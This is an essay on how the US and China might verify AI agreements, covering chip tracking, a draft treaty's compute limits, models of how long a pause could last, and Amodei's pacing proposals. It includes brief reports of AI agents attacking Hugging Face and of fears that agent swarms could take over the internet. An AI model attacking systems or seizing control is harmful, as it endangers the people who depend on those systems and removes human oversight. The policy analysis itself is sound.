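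China's experience gives some support to those who favor testing. Sheehan writes that China built its system for registering and testing AI models without dramatically slowing innovation. But those tests deal largely with political content, and a thorough search for dangerous abilities could take longer.

Neither government now wants to slow down. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering" in September and that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer argues that Beijing takes the risks seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem. If she is right, Chinese officials might gladly discuss how to test a model but still see any proposal to delay one as an attempt to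 hold China back.

Neither government can learn from parallel efforts whether a laboratory has stopped a risky training run, or whether it tested a model properly before using it in secret. American officials can check some of what they hear in the talks against the Chinese models they download. Chinese officials cannot download the leading American models, so they would have to take more on faith.

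## Proposed AI agreements that each side could check

Suppose the United States and China each promised to test every frontier model for its ability to help design a pathogen, and to release none that failed. Each government would want to know whether the version of the other's model that passed is the one people are using, whether the testers ran the test as agreed, and whether some laboratory in the other country has a stronger model that it never declared.

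Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, examine how states could check such promises without handing over their models, data and code. They consider only work that uses thousands of AI chips for months. They conclude that states could eventually do it with six largely independent kinds of evidence, but nobody has yet built or seriously tested many of the tools. The table groups two of the six together and adds the fingerprint of a model file, which is much older:

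| Method | What it could show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of a model file | Two files are identical | In everyday use |
| Security features inside chips | Which program a chip ran | Simple versions are common; versions that could withstand a hostile state are not |
| Taps on network cables | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Designs exist; the strongest need new hardware |
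| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything a member of staff knows | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Anything, including hidden sites | In use, but hard for outsiders to check |

### Checking a declared model

A computer can reduce a file of any size to a short string of characters, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters a single number in the file. Inspectors could record the hash of the model that passed the test and later compare it with the hash of the file in the data centre. This would reveal almost nothing to them about how the model works. But a match proves only that the data centre has the right file, and it could be using a different one to answer users.

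Inspectors could check what the chips are doing by taking a random sample of the answers that users received and running the same requests through the tested model, on computers that both sides trust. If a company secretly uses an untested model for 1 percent of its answers and inspectors check 300, they have about a 5 percent chance (0.99^300) of missing all of the untested model's answers. This works only if the company's records are complete and the inspectors can reproduce an answer exactly. The same model can give slightly different results on different runs, and Baker and colleagues discuss ways to control this.

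*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would sit on the network cables of a group of AI chips and keep an accurate record of their traffic, which both sides could check later. So far the device is a schematic design.

Agreements could also use attestation, in which a chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a statement about which program it has loaded. The same method could show that a test program ran unaltered on a particular model, while releasing only the score. That would help with the problem of secret tests, since Beijing could believe an American result without seeing the questions. But the signature is only as trustworthy as the company that made the chip. American firms design most AI chips, so China would have to trust American chips to provide accurate information about American laboratories.

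None of these methods can show whether a test is a good one. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that states could verify perfectly that a model scored below some limit and still not know whether the limit protects anyone. The two governments would still have to agree on how to test, which would require discussing methods they are reluctant to share.

### Finding an undeclared model

In a known data centre, inspectors can count the chips, measure the electricity and estimate how much computing the chips have done. If the declared work accounts for only half of that computing, the operator would need to explain the rest. A hidden data centre is harder to deal with, and the gateway device would not help because a hidden site would not have one.

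*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that a developer might split a large training run among several cloud companies, as people split bank transfers to stay below a reporting limit. A DNA buyer who divides an order among suppliers uses the same method. Banks still see the transfers, but a developer that owns its computers doesn't need an outside company.

The oldest safeguard against this is that someone who knows about a secret project may report it. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it that year is about 87 percent. If only 30 know, it is 26 percent. Thirty is the number of people who had special clearance at the Soviet virus institute Vector. A government that punishes informants can make these chances much lower. Baker and colleagues therefore look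 for ways to protect whistleblowers from their own state, which would be hard to achieve in an agreement with China.

There are already many ideas for such agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds many of the same policies in several of them. One of its sources lists up to a hundred ideas. Most of the missing work is engineering and trials, which governments could begin before they agree on any limits.

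### A draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide the full text of a treaty that would stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival.

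The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. The two would form its Executive Council, which acts only by consensus, and each could veto decisions by the treaty's technical staff. The main limits apply to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

- The treaty bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros).
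- It bans further training of an existing model above 10²³ operations.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Smaller runs need no approval.

These limits would rule out training another model with as much computation as China's DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. Training it took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the maximum. People could still use existing models of this kind.

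Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Their proposed agreement therefore tracks chips, which inspectors can count. Within 120 days, each country would have to register every group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' location, type and, where available, serial numbers. Owners would need approval to move the chips, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

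The figure of 16 makes it slow to break the ban with unregistered chips. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them do 6.4 × 10¹⁵. Reaching the limit then takes

10²⁴ / (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.56 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years. Scher and colleagues calculate two years, because they assume that the chips use a less precise number format, which doubles their speed, and that they run at half of their maximum. Either way, a cheat would want more chips. This table uses the slower speed and Scher and colleagues' judgement of how easily others could find a data centre of each size:

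| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 to 10 months | Below this size, discovery may become quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Probably fairly easy to find |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Easy to find |

The row for 1,000 chips is worrying because a state could complete a banned run in a month at a site that its rival might never notice. Satellites and electricity records are therefore not enough, and the treaty depends on tracking chips from the factory onwards. This is more practical than it sounds because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI processors, and one Dutch company makes the machines that print their finest details. But China is building its own supply chain, and inspectors would also have to find the chips that companies have already sold.

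Registered sites have a similar problem. At the same speed, 10,000 chips can do about 10²⁵ operations in a month. If inspectors can measure the total only to within 5 percent, the owner could hide a banned run by spreading it over two months. Power meters alone could not enforce the limit, so the treaty combines them with cameras, resident inspectors and repeat runs of declared work. Where inspectors still could not be sure, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

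Sensitive sites, such as military data centres, could admit fewer foreign inspectors and rely more on automatic monitoring, since no army would sign otherwise. But a government that wanted to cheat would probably do it at these sites, and Western inspectors never entered Russia's military laboratories in the 1990s. The Executive Council also has to approve challenge inspections, which investigate a particular suspicion. If its consensus rule applies to them, either superpower could block an inspection of itself.

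A state that broke the treaty would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and other members could then disrupt its AI projects. These threats might work against a small country, but the United States and China could do little to each other beyond ending the treaty and imposing sanctions unless they were willing to risk war.

Limits on computing also become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years, developers could match a training run that takes 10²⁴ operations today with about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the level that needs approval. The treaty would therefore ban research into better training methods. This ban is the hardest part of the treaty to check, because a few people can come up with a better method without using many chips. Scher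 and colleagues would rely on interviews and informants among the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills.

The assumption by Scher and colleagues in 2025 that it was fairly safe to let people keep running existing models has also held up poorly. They reasoned that these models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. By September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic was writing that AI's growing ability to build its successors was the main reason for much faster progress. Inspectors would now have to monitor what models are working on as well as whether anyone is training them. Scher and colleagues warned that this would be harder and might become impossible.

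They acknowledge that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI, burden industry and financial markets, risk exposing secrets and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. The United States would also give up its lead in AI. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative could be human extinction, but they concede that the political will does not exist. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding limits later. Those first measures would also be useful to governments that never want the full treaty.

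### How long a pause could last

Even a well-monitored pause may become harder to keep. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop improving their AI, one six months behind the other. Each fears that the other will secretly start again. Whether the pause holds depends on how long a country has to detect cheating and respond before the cheater gains a decisive advantage.

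At first the leader has plenty of time. In the model, the follower owes about 81 percent of its initial progress to ideas that spread from the leader, and this help fades as the gap closes. Catching a leader that has stopped therefore takes 12 months, twice the original lag. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. By month 24, a secret project could close the same gap in less than six months. Deterring it then requires more monitoring, and eventually the monitoring costs more than one of the countries gains from the pause:

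| Conditions | Last month in which the pause is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| Central example | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do matched, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The pause never starts |

Gan applies this to Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. Under Plan A, the two countries would reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. In Gan's example, even cheap monitoring would support only about half of that five-year pause.

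The exact months deserve little weight because they depend on invented payoffs and one scenario's guesses about the pace of AI. The reason for the decline is more convincing. If computing power makes cheating faster, an agreement that limits chip production as well as training should last longer, and the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues allows for such limits. However, Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring, so the pause would become unattractive sooner if inspections also exposed military secrets, as Coe and Vaynman fear.

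### Amodei's third step

Amodei's proposals are closer to what governments might consider. In June 2026 he called for compulsory outside testing of AI models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). Internationally, he wanted the coalition of democracies that Ryan criticised, and saw participation by all other countries as only a distant hope.

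Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, gave authoritarian governments a more definite place. Two things had alarmed him over the summer: AI's role in building new AI, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. He proposed slowing AI progress in three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
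3. Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", and take the difficulty of verification seriously.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei's third step would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and compulsory testing before release. A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself might follow. He thinks a complete global pause is unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

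The narrow agreements look the most promising, since neither government wants terrorists to have a biological weapon. Each could also partly check the other's compliance by questioning its public models. But the burden would be unequal, because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. A serious ban on models that help people make biological weapons might therefore force Chinese companies to stop publishing the weights of their best models. The leading American companies would not have to make that change.

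A speed limit would be much harder to check because the work takes place inside laboratories. Amodei regards the embedded evaluators, who would have desks, badges and company laptops, as the key to verification. They could tell the American public a lot about Anthropic. But Washington seems unlikely to give a Chinese evaluator the same access, and Beijing would have little reason to trust a report by Americans alone.

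He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet. But he also argues in his essay that if the United States widened its lead over the next three to five years, there would be more room to negotiate limits with China. If he is right about the danger, the main negotiation could come years too late, and the narrow agreements would only partly reduce the risk until then.

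TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes the CEO as wanting to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". He would do this by denying China advanced chips and stopping its companies from training their models on American ones. His worry about Chinese power seems sincere, but these measures would also protect Anthropic from competitors.

Beijing responded more to the restrictions than to the offer. Two days later, the foreign ministry dismissed his essay as fearmongering and warned against "confrontation and vicious competition", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Its more serious argument was that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control of AI (The Straits Times' *China's Global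 Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*). If China cannot learn from others' safety failures, it may repeat them.

Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, thinks Amodei undermines his own proposal with his language. Falcucci's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, cites a study in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. Chinese officials have little reason to help with a plan whose stated aims include keeping China behind, although governments can negotiate while insulting each other, as the superpowers did in the Cold War.

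A more modest first step, recommended by IFP, is for the United States to use its existing AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI ability and to prepare verification measures. Neither side would have to slow down yet. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. If the two countries don't develop verification tools before a crisis, they may want an agreement but have no way to check it.

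### Who would accept second place?

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, start from the objection, unanswered in Amodei's plan, that China will not sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that if the United States wants a mutual slowdown, it must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI development. US controls on chip exports are the obvious means. China would then be choosing between a restrained race and one it had even less chance of winning.

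A small calculation shows when such a threat might work. Let leading in AI be worth 10 to a country and trailing be worth 2. Let c be the probability that China overtakes the United States if the race continues, and let the dangers of the race cost each country 1. Racing is then worth

- 10c + 2(1 − c) − 1 = 1 + 8c to China
- 10(1 − c) + 2c − 1 = 9 − 8c to the United States.

Suppose that freezing the race where it stands is worth 4 to China and 8 to the United States. China prefers the freeze if c is below 0.375, and the United States prefers it if c is above 0.125. The limits move if the terms or the dangers change:

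| Situation | China agrees if c is below | The United States agrees if c is above |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| American concessions make the freeze worth 5 to China and 7 to the United States | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The dangers of the race cost each country 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

Throttling lowers c, which can make China willing to negotiate. But if it lowers c too far, the United States expects to win anyway and no longer wants a deal. Concessions to China make it more willing to agree but make the United States less willing. Only a greater fear of the race itself makes both countries more willing.

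The two governments may disagree about c. If Beijing puts it at 0.45 and Washington at 0.1, both refuse the first deal, Washington refuses the second, and both accept a freeze in the third case. This is close to the present situation, except that neither government seems frightened enough. The example assumes that both would keep the deal, so in practice they would also need good verification.

The gap in resources is probably large. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, although definitions vary and a count of buildings does not measure computing power. An American president who believes in that advantage will want a lot in return for giving it up. Bauschard also warns that an overwhelming American lead might make China think it is running out of time to act. A March 2025 report by FP Analytics,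 which he cites, raised the possibility that Beijing would then move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI projects. Throttling could therefore lead to conflict instead of negotiation.

Giving China chips is the concession most likely to win its consent, but it would also make the agreement harder to enforce. In Gan's model, a follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

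The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues offers China better terms than Amodei's proposal does, with an equal seat on the council and the same limits on training as the United States. The United States would keep its existing models, which are better than China's, but it could not use its larger stock of chips to stay ahead. Washington has signed equal limits before, when it and Moscow had roughly equal arsenals, but this treaty would require the United States to give up an advantage that it still expects to grow.

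Baker and colleagues point to a possible compromise in which the United States would sell China more chips for civilian work if it could verify that they weren't used in projects it considers dangerous. American companies would earn more, and China would get computing power it now lacks. But Beijing would have to rely on chips that send information to a rival and might contain a hidden off switch. Foreign-designed locks for nuclear weapons raised the same suspicion. China could reduce the risk by examining the designs or making the monitoring parts itself, but American officials would then have to decide whether to trust those parts.
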